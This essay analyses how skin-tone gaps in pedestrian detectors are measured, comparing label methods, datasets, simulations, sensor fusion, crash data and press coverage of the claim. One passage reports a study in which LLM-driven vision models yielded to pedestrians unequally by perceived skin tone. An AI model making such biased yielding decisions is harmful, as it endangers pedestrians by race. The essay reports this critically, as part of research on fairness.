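Awasthi and colleagues suggest relabelling the least certain cases first to save effort. In their experiment on the census records, this required far fewer new labels than choosing cases at random. For pedestrians, the natural place to start would be the people on whom the crowd workers split two to one. But this would miss anyone whom all three workers mislabelled, which is the kind of error most likely to distort the gap.

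Relabelling helps only if the new labels are more accurate than the old ones. Showing annotators the same crops again would mostly repeat the original errors. BDD100K's images come from forty-second video clips, so annotators could instead watch the clip, which may show the pedestrian walking out of the shade.

### Probabilities instead of labels

Another option is not to force a choice. Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups, according to the probability that they belong to each. If someone has a 70% chance of having dark skin, they count as 0.7 of a person in the dark group and 0.3 in the light group. The miss rate for dark-skinned people is then

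$$\frac{\text{sum of the probabilities of dark skin for the missed people}}{\text{sum of the probabilities of dark skin for everyone}}$$

In the example of the two neighbourhoods, using probabilities gives the correct difference in approval rates, 40 points, because the bank treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike. Chen and colleagues prove that the method is accurate, given enough data, if people with the same evidence have the same outcomes on average whichever group they are in. In a second example, the bank approves the disadvantaged group slightly more often within each neighbourhood, but the advantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher. Assigning people to their neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 46 points, and using probabilities gives 18.

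That condition may fail in a skin-tone audit, where the evidence is the crop. If the detector misses dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people in similar conditions, which is what the audit tests, two people whose crops look equally ambiguous to an annotator may have different chances of being detected. The method then blends their results and understates the gap. It understated the gaps in the mortgage data in this way, while fixed labels overstated them.

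The probabilities also have to be accurate. The share of workers who voted "dark" measures how much the workers agree, which can differ from the probability that the person has dark skin. If all three workers vote "dark" because a light-skinned person is standing in shade, the person gets a 100% probability of having dark skin.

### Bounds on the gap

When neither relabelling nor good probabilities are available, an auditor can calculate the largest and smallest gaps that the data allow. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) develops this approach for cases where one dataset has the outcomes and another has the group labels. It shows that such data are usually consistent with a range of gaps, so any single figure depends on assumptions that the data cannot be used to check. The auditor can still reach a conclusion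 if the range is narrow or lies entirely on one side of zero.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,466 training pedestrians without a skin-tone label. If they are all really people, Faster R-CNN missed 10% of them (147), and the existing labels are correct, then the gap is largest when all 147 missed people have dark skin and the other 1,319 have light skin. It is smallest when the reverse is true.

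| Assumption about the people without a label | Possible gap for Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|
| None | −9.5 to +14.5 points |
| 22% of them have dark skin | −5.6 to +11.4 points |
| 22% have dark skin, and the two groups' miss rates differ by at most 5 points | −3.3 to −0.4 points |

Without assumptions, the range is too wide to be useful. Under the last set of assumptions, Faster R-CNN misses light-skinned people more often, before allowing for sampling error. But the 22% comes only from people whose skin tone was clear enough to label. If darker skin is harder to identify in poor light, the share of darker-skinned people is higher among those who couldn't be labelled. The 5-point limit is also a guess about what the audit is trying to measure.

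## Other ways to measure the gap

Relabelling a sample could correct the BDD100K results, but it would still depend on people judging skin tone from street footage. Researchers have also used clearer photographs, asked people about their own skin, assigned labels with software and simulated pedestrians with chosen skin tones. The results of these methods don't yet agree, and two image collections built for fairness testing even gave opposite results.

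### FACET: annotators label photographs

Researchers at Meta built *FACET* from about 32,000 photographs, in which annotators labelled 50,000 people. The researchers looked for captions that suggested one of 52 kinds of people, such as nurses, guitarists and skateboarders. Three trained annotators judged each person's skin tone, and each had to choose at least two neighbouring tones on the Monk scale. Annotators marked the skin tone of 37% of the people as unknown.

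The researchers also dealt with a problem that affects BDD100K, where some boxes include a person's belongings. Many trainee annotators drew boxes around both a person and the object that person was holding, such as a guitar. The researchers corrected this before letting the trainees label images for the benchmark.

The researchers then tested Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer backbone trained on COCO, the same basic design as one of the models in the 2019 study. They measured recall, the share of people the detector finds, which is 100% minus the miss rate. These are some of the results:

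| Monk tone | Found at IoU 0.5 | Found at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 (darkest) | 96.5% | 80.4% |

Recall is lower for the darkest tone than for the lightest, by 1.9 points at an IoU of 0.5 and by 4.6 points at 0.75. About 3% of the people, or over 1,000, are labelled tone 10. The usual calculation gives margins of error of about 1 and 2.4 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

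Comparing broader groups of tones gives smaller gaps. With each tone weighted by its number of people, the gap between tones 1–3 and tones 8–10 is about 0.7 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and 2 points at 0.75. As in the 2019 validation images, most of the difference is in how tightly the boxes fit.

The results by hair type suggest that something other than skin tone may be involved. At an IoU of 0.5, the detector found people with tones 8–10 slightly more often than people with tones 1–3 for five of the six hair types. Among people with straight hair, it found 99.1% of those with tones 8–10 and 98.4% of those with tones 1–3. Bald people were the exception, at 96.7% and 99.0%, but the collection includes only about 1,000 of them. Most of the overall gap at 0.5 therefore probably comes from people whose hair type annotators marked as unknown, about 45% of the total. A hat or an awkward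 angle could hide someone's hair and also make them harder to detect.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a different detector, DETR, on the same photographs. DETR is a transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of an image to any other. It generally found lighter-skinned people more often, including when Pathiraja and colleagues darkened the images by multiplying every pixel value by a number below 1. (This is a poor imitation of night, because a real camera would amplify the weak signal and add noise.)

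Pathiraja and colleagues then kept only photographs in which every labelled person had the same Monk tone, so that they could assign false positives to a skin-tone group. In these photographs the result reversed, and DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct boxes. They suggest that detection changes when people with different skin tones appear together. But the filter probably also removed many group photographs, in which people partly hide one another, and the remaining photographs may show different places and activities for each tone.

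Among people whom the FACET annotators had marked as well lit, those with lighter skin had the advantage. Among those marked as dimly lit, the groups did about equally well. One would expect the opposite if low light were the main reason for a gap.

FACET's photographs differ a lot from dashcam frames. Fewer than a third contain more than one labelled person, and annotators described 80% of the people as well lit. A detector that finds over 96% of the people in every group in these photographs could still perform unequally on distant pedestrians at night.

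### FHIBE: people describe themselves

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a dataset by Sony researchers containing 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas. The people pictured consented to this use, were paid, and reported their own skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale instead of having annotators judge it. Annotators marked 33 body landmarks, such as knees and elbows, and outlined each person. Software then drew the smallest box around each outline, so all the boxes follow the same rule.

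This approach is expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for the photographs, including those it later rejected, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform.

Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin in FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy in FHIBE also varied with body pose (such as lying down), contact with another person (such as hugging), the shape of the image and the number of visible body landmarks. When they compared skin tones only among images with many visible landmarks, they found no statistically significant differences in Faster R-CNN's accuracy. They conclude that most of the disparity comes from people whose bodies are partly hidden.

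That is plausible, but the test doesn't prove that skin tone has no effect. A smaller set of images makes any gap harder to detect, and a person in full view is easy to find whatever their skin tone.

The photographs' origins may also help explain the disagreement. About 45% of FHIBE's images are from Africa and 4% from Europe, while an estimated 3% of FACET's are from Africa and 50% from Europe. In both collections, skin tone probably correlates with differences in cameras, clothing and surroundings, which may favour different groups in each collection.

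Self-reporting also produces errors. In the colorimeter study by Howard and colleagues, people's Fitzpatrick answers matched their measured skin lightness only moderately well. Some senders may also have submitted pictures of other people, in which case the skin tone they reported was a guess about someone else. The Sony team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked a random 400 of the remaining people and found photographs of 14 of them online. They removed those 14 too, but estimate that about 3.5% of the people they did not check are similarly suspicious.

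FHIBE's images look even less like street scenes than FACET's. The subjects are usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre. Each image shows one or two consenting people, and the researchers used software to paint over bystanders. They also required at least three recognisable facial landmarks in every image, which rules out most people walking away from the camera. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the dataset's purpose as testing computer vision across different people, cameras and environments, so it was not designed specifically for driving.

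### Labels assigned by software

A program could label the skin tone of far more street pedestrians than either BDD100K study included, at little cost. Matias and colleagues trained one, SkinToneNet, on the faces in their Skin Tone in the Wild dataset. It assigns one of the ten Monk tones to a picture of a face.

On new people from the same dataset, SkinToneNet came within one tone of the label 90% of the time, by a measure that gives rare tones extra weight. The annotators came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. But on FACET, SkinToneNet matched the exact label only 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time. Random guessing would come within one tone about 28% of the time.

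The 90% figure is for whole pictures, and it fell to 76% when SkinToneNet was given only the skin. The program may be using the surroundings to allow for the lighting, as people do. It may also have learned that certain backgrounds or features tend to go with certain skin tones. Matias and colleagues found that the parts of the image that influenced it most were mainly the face and nearby skin, which makes the second explanation less likely. They also report that harsh shadows, overexposure and underexposure can shift the predicted tone.

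Some programs that label skin tone appear more accurate than they are because the same people appear in the training and test images. When Matias and colleagues tested SkinToneNet with this overlap, it chose the exact tone 91% of the time, averaged over the tones. The same version chose the exact tone only 36% of the time for people who were not in its training images. Matias and colleagues have used SkinToneNet to count skin tones in collections of faces, which is easier than labelling pedestrians, but it has not produced an estimate of a detection gap.

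Another option is to label skin tone with CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP scores how well a written description fits a picture, so a user can give it descriptions of a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person and take the better match as the label. Fair-Ped (2025) uses CLIP to evaluate the fairness of pedestrian detectors. Khoshkdahan, who also worked on Fair-Ped, and colleagues describe it as a fairness evaluation based on visual attributes. Such a method can measure a skin-tone gap only if CLIP recognises skin tone well enough in pictures of pedestrians.

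Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, tested how well CLIP labels pedestrians' skin colour. They used 19,090 crops from CARLA, a driving simulator that records the true skin colour of every pedestrian. CLIP was right 73% of the time. It correctly labelled 83% of the white pedestrians and 65% of the dark-skinned ones.

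This is only a modest improvement on guessing. The paper lists 12,119 white pedestrians, so always answering "white" would be right 63% of the time. (The accuracy figures fit a nearly even split better, in which case always giving the commoner answer would be right about 52% of the time.)

Errors at this rate would make a real gap look much smaller. Suppose 22% of pedestrians have dark skin, as in the BDD100K training labels, and CLIP's errors are unrelated to whether a pedestrian is detected. Only 52% of the people it labels dark would have dark skin, and 89% of those it labels light would have light skin. By the shrinkage formula for random errors, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4.

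CLIP's labels also depend on how the user words the descriptions. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to label whether people in celebrity photographs were pale. When they replaced the single description for each label with several, including words such as "sickly" and "tanned", the share of pale people CLIP identified rose from 41% to 81%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84% to 56%. Its labels for the colours of pedestrians' shirts and trousers were also strongly correlated, apparently because it responded to the main colour in the picture, so dark clothes might affect its skin labels as well. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not test skin colour on real street crops because the two real datasets they used had too little variation.

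### Why a classifier can share the detector's failures

A skin-tone classifier and a pedestrian detector use the same pixels, so deep shade can make both fail on the same people. This leads to the differential labelling error described earlier.

Suppose 800 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned people walk past a camera, and a fifth of each group is in deep shade. The detector misses 5% of people in good light, 25% of light-skinned people in shade and 50% of dark-skinned people in shade. The classifier is always right in good light, but gives everyone in shade the same label.

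| Labels used | Miss rate, light | Miss rate, dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True skin tones | 9.0% | 14.0% | +5.0 points |
| Classifier calls everyone in shade light | 11.0% | 5.0% | −6.0 points |
| Classifier calls everyone in shade dark | 5.0% | 18.9% | +13.9 points |

The measured gap would reverse if a skin-tone classifier gave the most common label whenever the skin was not visible, and would nearly triple if the classifier labelled people in darkness as dark-skinned.

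Human annotators face the same problem, but they can mark a person as "cannot be determined", while a classifier that has to choose a tone assigns one to every person. Giving the classifier the whole frame, or several frames of the same person, would add evidence that the detector did not have.

### Simulated and edited pedestrians

In a simulator, the tester chooses the pedestrian's skin tone, so nobody has to judge it from an image. Ideally, the tester produces two images that differ only in skin tone. If the detector finds the person in one and misses them in the other, skin tone caused the difference.

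Pairs of images are also more informative than separate groups of people. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 pairs, and the detector misses 100 people in both versions, 30 only when their skin is dark and 10 only when it is light. The gap is (30 − 10) / 1,000, or 2 points, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - (30-10)^2/1000}}{1000} = 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. With the same miss rates (13% and 11%) in two separate groups of 1,000 people, the margin would be about 2.8 points. Pairing helps because the people who are missed in both versions no longer add noise to the comparison.

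Pathiraja and colleagues came fairly close to this design using CARLA. They drove a simulated car through a town where every pedestrian was a copy of one character and took a picture every five seconds, which produced roughly 1,000 images per drive. They repeated the drive with other characters in similar clothes and with increasing amounts of fog, then tested DETR on the images.

DETR did clearly worse on children, but skin tone made little difference to how often it found the pedestrians. Pathiraja and colleagues note, however, that its confidence was relatively low for the darker-skinned character. They suggest that DETR responds to the whole figure rather than to exposed skin, because a transformer processes the whole image rather than only neighbouring pixels. Maps of the image areas that DETR used are consistent with this, but they judged the maps by eye.

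The main weakness is that Pathiraja and colleagues used only one character for each skin tone. Characters can also differ in face, hair and build, and CARLA offers only about 50, with no easy way to customise them. In the gender comparison, the researchers used three men and three women, and the difference in average recall between a man and a woman in clear weather ranged from 0.02 to 4.71 points, depending on the pair. Comparing only one pair could therefore miss a skin-tone gap of several points or show one that doesn't exist.

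Even a perfect pair of characters would test only what the simulator reproduces. Real skin reflects glare as well as colour, and a real camera adjusts its exposure, adds noise in dim light and compresses the picture. If the simulated camera adds no noise at night, the test cannot find a gap caused by noise. Pathiraja and colleagues also noticed a fault in CARLA's weather, where adding clouds darkens the sky but brightens the overall light. A detector trained on photographs may also perform differently on computer graphics than on real people, so a result in either direction might not hold on real streets.

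Editing real photographs would keep the real street and camera. An editor could find the skin in an image and multiply the light it reflects by 0.38, the ratio of average African to Caucasian skin reflectance given earlier.

This simple edit is not quite realistic. It darkens the glare on the skin, which should stay about the same. It also scales the noise down along with the colour, whereas a real dark face in dim light would be noisier relative to its brightness. An AI image editor could handle glare better but might also change the person's hair, clothes or outline. Editing the skin without changing its tone would test whether the editing itself affects the detector's results.

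Both methods isolate the effect of skin colour, so they don't measure whether detectors miss dark-skinned people more often in practice. If dark-skinned people in some city walk along badly lit roads more often than others do, they could face a higher risk even from a detector that passes every paired test.

### Controlling for pose and occlusion

A third approach compares real pedestrians who are equally difficult to detect. This requires knowing which features make a pedestrian difficult to detect, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured several in their study of eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. They had no skin-tone labels, so their results don't directly measure a skin-tone gap.

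Every pedestrian in their sample was taller than 60 pixels. Labels marked 17 points on each person's body, such as ankles and elbows, and whether each point was hidden. The researchers used these points to classify pose automatically. For example, they counted the legs as "aligned" if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together, which usually means the person is standing still. The dataset also records which way each person faces.

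These are the average differences in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the detectors missed 22.5% of people overall:

| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Lower-body joint hidden or visible | 21.1 points |
| Upper-body joint hidden or visible | 12.2 points |
| Point on the head hidden or visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs aligned or apart | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side or from behind | 6.3 points |
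| Elbows straight or bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side or from the front | 3.0 points |

In each row, the detectors missed the first kind of pedestrian more often. The pose differences kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues used only people taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant figures do not explain them. The differences overlap, because a parked car may hide someone's ankles, knees and hips at once. Of the detectors, Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people and had the smallest differences. Its pose differences were all below 1 point when the researchers applied no confidence threshold.

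Differences this large can create a skin-tone gap even if skin tone has no effect on detection. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people whose legs are visible and 26% of people whose legs are hidden. If 20% of light-skinned and 30% of dark-skinned people have hidden legs, the miss rates are 9.2% and 11.3%. This 2.1-point gap is about as large as most of the gaps in the published 2023 results.

An auditor can remove this effect by comparing the groups separately in each situation *k* and then averaging the differences with the same weights *w<sub>k</sub>* for both groups:

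$$\text{adjusted gap} = \sum_k w_k\,(m_{D,k} - m_{L,k})$$

Here *m<sub>D,k</sub>* and *m<sub>L,k</sub>* are the miss rates for dark-skinned and light-skinned people in that situation. In the example, both differences are zero, so the adjusted gap is zero.

The 2019 study made a simple version of this comparison by leaving out everyone marked as occluded, which slightly widened the gap in the validation images. But BDD100K's yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a hidden hand from a hidden lower body. Labelled body points would allow a finer comparison, but the groups would be small. Three viewing directions, two leg positions, two elbow positions and a visible or hidden lower body make 24 combinations, so the 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the training images would average only about 33 per combination.

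The adjustment can also remove part of the real risk from the measured gap. If dark-skinned people in a city are more often partly hidden because their streets have more parked cars, a detector that performs badly on hidden people will miss dark-skinned people more often. The unadjusted gap includes those extra misses, but the adjusted gap leaves them out because it compares detection rates among otherwise similar pedestrians.

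### The designs compared

| Design | Source of the skin-tone label | Result for detecting people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K street images (Wilson and colleagues) | Crowd workers and researchers | AP75 11.2 points lower for dark skin in validation images, no gap in training images | Light can affect both labels and detection |
| *FACET* | Three trained annotators | Recall 1.9 points (IoU 0.5) or 4.6 points (IoU 0.75) lower for the darkest tone than the lightest | Few scenes resemble a dashcam's view |
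| FHIBE (Xiang and colleagues) | The people pictured | Better for darker skin, with no significant difference for Faster R-CNN when most of the body is visible | Subjects are close, centred and facing the camera |
| SkinToneNet (Matias and colleagues) | A program trained on faces | None | Within one tone on only 70% of FACET labels |
| CLIP (Gannamaneni and colleagues) | A general image-and-text model | None | 73% accurate on simulated pedestrians |
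| CARLA (Pathiraja and colleagues) | Chosen by the tester | Little effect of skin tone | One character per skin tone, simulated light and camera |
| Pose and occlusion (Khoshkdahan and colleagues) | None | No skin-tone result, but a hidden lower-body joint adds 21.1 points to the miss rate | Needs skin-tone labels and many more dark-skinned pedestrians |

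## What the results say about cars on the road

None of these studies tested a real car. They ran detectors on single images, whereas a car's software uses many images in a row, and often other sensors, to decide when to brake. Public discussion has mostly ignored this difference. Journalists and campaigners used the results to claim that self-driving cars miss dark-skinned people, and a correction in May 2026 went too far in the other direction.

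### How the claim spread

In *Study: Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble Detecting People of Color* (March 2019), Brasuell quoted the journalist Sigal Samuel's warning that self-driving cars may be more of a danger to people with dark skin than to their white friends. Streetsblog California's *Study: AVs May Not Detect Darker-Skinned Pedestrians as Often as Lighter Ones* (2020) has "may" in its title, but its first sentence states as fact that driverless cars are worse at detecting darker skin. The article puts the difference at 4 to 10 percent. That range comes from differences in average precision, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of people a car fails to detect.

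The claim also reached specialists. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Automated and Connected Vehicles*, a list of resources on pedestrian safety, refers to "algorithmic biases that make AVs worse at detecting pedestrians of color". There was some early disagreement. *'No reason' self-driving cars would be racist, says safety expert* describes a report that warned about "dark-skinned faces in the dark" and blamed design teams made up mostly of young men. The expert in the headline rejected that view.

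In August 2023, King's College London announced the second study under a headline about "driverless cars". Jie Zhang, a co-author, acknowledged in the press release that carmakers don't publish details of their detection software, but argued that they usually build on the same open-source systems, so the researchers could be "quite sure" that carmakers had the same problem. The release also said that a shortage of dark-skinned people in training images was a major cause of the problem. The study could not have shown this, because it tested ready-made detectors and did not vary their training.

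Government Technology ran an article titled *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* and answered "It appears so". The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reported the preprint's gap of 7.52 percentage points as "7.52%", and that figure was still on its page in July 2026.

The study even entered a public record of harm caused by AI. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* is an entry in a monitor that sorts news into "incidents", where AI has led to harm, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. The AI-generated text in the entry calls the study an incident. It lists 13 news articles about the study and classifies nine as incidents and four as hazards, with different labels for two editions of the same Business Insider story. One explanation describes the harm as "realized and documented", although the study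 measured boxes on photographs and no one was hurt. (The OECD notes that the monitor does not represent its official views.)

By then Li and colleagues had replaced the result with a published average gap of −0.44 points. The King's release still had no correction in September 2025, about 17 months after the preprint's title changed, and the OECD entry had none on 9 May 2026.

That month *The Atlantic* published an essay by Xochitl Gonzalez, "People Who Don't Like People Are Making All of Our Decisions". *Self-Driving Cars* (AllSides, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that replacing taxi drivers removes valuable contact between people of different backgrounds. Gonzalez also wrote that self-driving cars are "less able to detect people of color", citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group.

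Writing in *The Argument*, Kelsey Piper followed the citation and found that the group referred to "studies" without linking to any. Piper asked the group for its sources but had received no reply by publication. A search found the King's release, the preprint it was based on, the published paper, which reported a different result, and the 2019 study. Piper concluded that the claim in *The Atlantic* "appears to be entirely false".

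The Union of Concerned Scientists then revised *Self-Driving Cars Explained* (2017), apparently the page at issue, on 19 May 2026. Piper had quoted the group as saying that automated vehicles "are less able" to detect people of color and children. The group now says that the computer vision systems in these vehicles "may be less able" to do so, and gives no reason for the change. The new wording is more cautious and rightly refers to computer vision. But it still describes the tested systems as being "in automated vehicles", and neither study tested software from an automated vehicle.

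### From research detectors to commercial software

Carmakers may start from open-source designs, as Zhang says, but knowing which design a carmaker used would not be enough to predict the skin-tone gap in the finished product. A detector's behaviour also depends on its training images, its camera and the confidence threshold its users choose. In the published 2023 results for eight open-source detectors, some did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians and others did worse on lighter-skinned ones.

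The two studies don't support Piper's broader conclusion that early vision algorithms were worse at detecting people of color, "and then they got better and now show no racial disparities". Both studies include Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, and in the 2019 study it already did about equally well on the two groups when a box needed an IoU of only 0.5 to count as a detection. The studies' results differ mostly because they measured different things on different sets of people.

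The published average is also weak evidence that no disparity exists. It has a margin of error of up to 2.8 points, uses the 2019 labels, and leaves out everyone whose skin tone the annotators could not determine. In *FACET*, detection was slightly worse for people with the darkest skin, which counts against a general claim of equality.

In a footnote, Piper doubts that Tesla's cars, which rely on cameras alone, have a disparity, because good modern systems don't seem to have one. Zhang makes the opposite inference, but both reason from open-source detectors to commercial software that neither study tested.

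### From a missed box to a collision

A car's camera takes many pictures a second, and its software links the boxes from successive frames into a track, which records where a person is and how they are moving. Tracking software typically requires a few matching boxes before it accepts a new track, so that one false box doesn't make the car brake. It also keeps an established track going through a few frames without a matching box. A single missed box therefore often has no effect, but several in a row delay the car's reaction.

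Results on still images can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in single images, and that a car takes ten pictures a second. If each miss is an independent accident, the chance of missing the same person for half a second, or five frames in a row, is

$$0.05^5 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

If a detector misses the same 5% of people in every frame and always finds everyone else, a person's chance of never being detected is one in 20. Real detectors fall between this case and one where misses are independent from frame to frame, because a person in deep shade usually stays there for more than one frame. A skin-tone gap of 2 or 3 points could therefore disappear in a moving car or persist in full. BDD100K's labelled images can't show which, because they include only one frame from each clip.

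How much a delay matters depends on the space available. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a* needs

$$\text{stopping distance} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14.4 metres to stop. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead, the car stops just in time. If missed frames delay its reaction by another half second, it hits the person at about 30 km/h. But if the person was in view from 40 metres away, the car would still stop in time with the same delay.

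This arithmetic also limits what the skin-tone results can show about braking. The people labelled in BDD100K were mostly within about 12 metres of the camera, and a car travelling at 40 km/h would need to react before they came that close. The detections that matter most at ordinary city speeds are of people who are farther away and appear smaller in the image, and the 2019 labels don't cover them.

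Detecting an object may not be enough to avoid hitting it. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vehicle had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path.

### Lidar, radar and cameras

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar. Lidar measures the distance to a surface by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Both emit their own signals, so they work in the dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses all three, along with detailed maps.

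Sensor fusion combines the sensors' results, and its effect on a skin-tone gap depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera misses 5% of light-skinned people and 8% of dark-skinned people, and a lidar misses 2% of each group, independently of the camera.

| System | Misses, light | Misses, dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Lidar alone | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
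| Reacts if either sensor finds the person | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06 points |
| Reacts only if both find the person | 6.9% | 9.8% | 2.9 points |

If the car reacts when either sensor detects a pedestrian, the gap almost disappears, although dark-skinned people are still 1.6 times as likely to be missed as light-skinned people. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, which would reduce false alarms, nearly all of the camera's gap remains. Real systems use more complicated rules, and many feed data from several sensors into one network. The sensors' failures are also not fully independent, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar at once.

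Piper writes that lidar and radar "will obviously be race-agnostic", and that the research on cameras is therefore irrelevant to Waymo's safety. The first claim is plausible. Most automotive lidars use near-infrared light, often at a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, and melanin absorbs much less of this light than of visible light. Light and dark skin should therefore differ less in lidar data than in camera images. Some lidars use a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres, at which water in the skin absorbs most of the light whatever the skin's colour. The body reflects automotive radar mainly because of the water it contains, so melanin should hardly affect the reflection.

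Any remaining difference in reflectance would mostly matter at long range. The echo from a surface that fills the laser beam weakens with the square of the distance, so the maximum range varies with the square root of reflectance. If a lidar can barely detect one surface at 100 metres, it could detect another that reflects half as much at up to about 71 metres. That is still much farther away than the pedestrians in the skin-tone studies were.

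Clothing probably affects lidar echoes more than skin does, because it covers most of the body. Some black fabrics reflect near-infrared light well and others poorly, so echoes from two people dressed in black can differ greatly in strength. Piper cites no measurements of echoes from skin or clothes. Even equally strong echoes would not guarantee that people are detected equally well, because software still has to recognise a cluster of lidar points as a person, and developers train it on examples, as they do with cameras.

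Waymo's cars use cameras as well as lidar, so Piper's conclusion that the camera research is irrelevant to them is too strong. But lidar gives them a second way to detect someone the cameras miss. A car that relies on cameras alone lacks this backup, so a gap in its detector could affect its braking more directly. Its software can still use several cameras and many frames, which the studies did not test.

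A car can also detect a pedestrian and fail to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choices of general-purpose AI models varied with pedestrians' traits. One vision model chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and none of those it classified as dark. The tests used text descriptions and still images rather than vehicles. The vision models also supplied the skin-tone labels, so lighting or surroundings could have influenced both the labels and the decisions to stop.

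### What crash records can show

Crashes are the most direct evidence of danger, but there are few to study. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes involving highly automated vehicles in the United States from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even very minor contacts, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways.

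Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human drivers' rate. Waymo's pedestrian crash rate was therefore 76% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. On this evidence alone, Waymo's cars could be much safer for pedestrians than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

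Teoh and colleagues did not code pedestrians' skin tone, race or any other personal trait, and one crash couldn't have revealed a disparity anyway. Across all the companies, 39 reported incidents involved contact with a pedestrian, but the researchers judged 33 too minor for a police report. Contact also doesn't always mean that the car failed to detect the person. Among the 20 more serious collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and users of devices such as scooters, the automated vehicle struck the other road user in only three.

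Detecting even a large disparity from crashes of this kind would take many years. Suppose 22% of the pedestrians near Waymo's cars have dark skin, as in the 2019 training labels, and that they are twice as likely to be hit as light-skinned pedestrians. They would then make up 36% of those hit. An analyst would need about 75 crashes for an 80% chance of distinguishing 36% from 22%. At one crash per 50 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 3.7 billion miles. That would take 18 years at the pace Waymo announced in spring 2026, about 4 million miles a week, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. The analyst would also need to know how many people of each skin tone walked near the cars.

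Crash rates can still put a limit on the danger, even without anyone's skin tone. By Waymo's own figures, as Piper reports them, its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Take that figure as correct, and assume again that 22% of pedestrians have dark skin and that human drivers injure both groups at the same rate. In the most unequal case possible, every pedestrian injured in a Waymo crash would have dark skin. Their rate of injury would then be

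$$\frac{0.08}{0.22} = 0.36$$

of the rate with human drivers, or 64% lower. Dark-skinned pedestrians could thus be safer around these cars than around human drivers even if the cars were very unfair. The calculation depends on a company's figure for one fleet, however, and applies only to vehicles that are much safer overall. It says nothing about ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, or about other companies' automated vehicles.

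### Braking tests and dummies

Testing automatic emergency braking doesn't require a long wait for crashes. Testers drive a car towards a dummy pedestrian and record whether the car stops and, if not, how fast it hits the dummy. This method tests the camera, any other sensors, the software and the brakes together, and the carmaker doesn't have to disclose how its detector works. It would also provide the objective safety measurements that Zhang called for in the King's release.

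A test with a pedestrian dummy can reveal a skin-tone gap only if testers repeat each run with lighter and darker faces and hands, while keeping the clothes, speed and lighting the same. A dark covering that looks realistic on camera could still reflect a lidar's infrared light differently from real dark skin, which would change the lidar's results in a way that real skin would not.

Crash-test dummies for car occupants show what can happen when tests represent only some of the people at risk. Caroline Criado Perez, who wrote *Invisible Women*, has pointed out that almost all of these dummies were based on the average American man of the 1970s. She links this to studies in which women were 17% more likely than men to die in a car crash.
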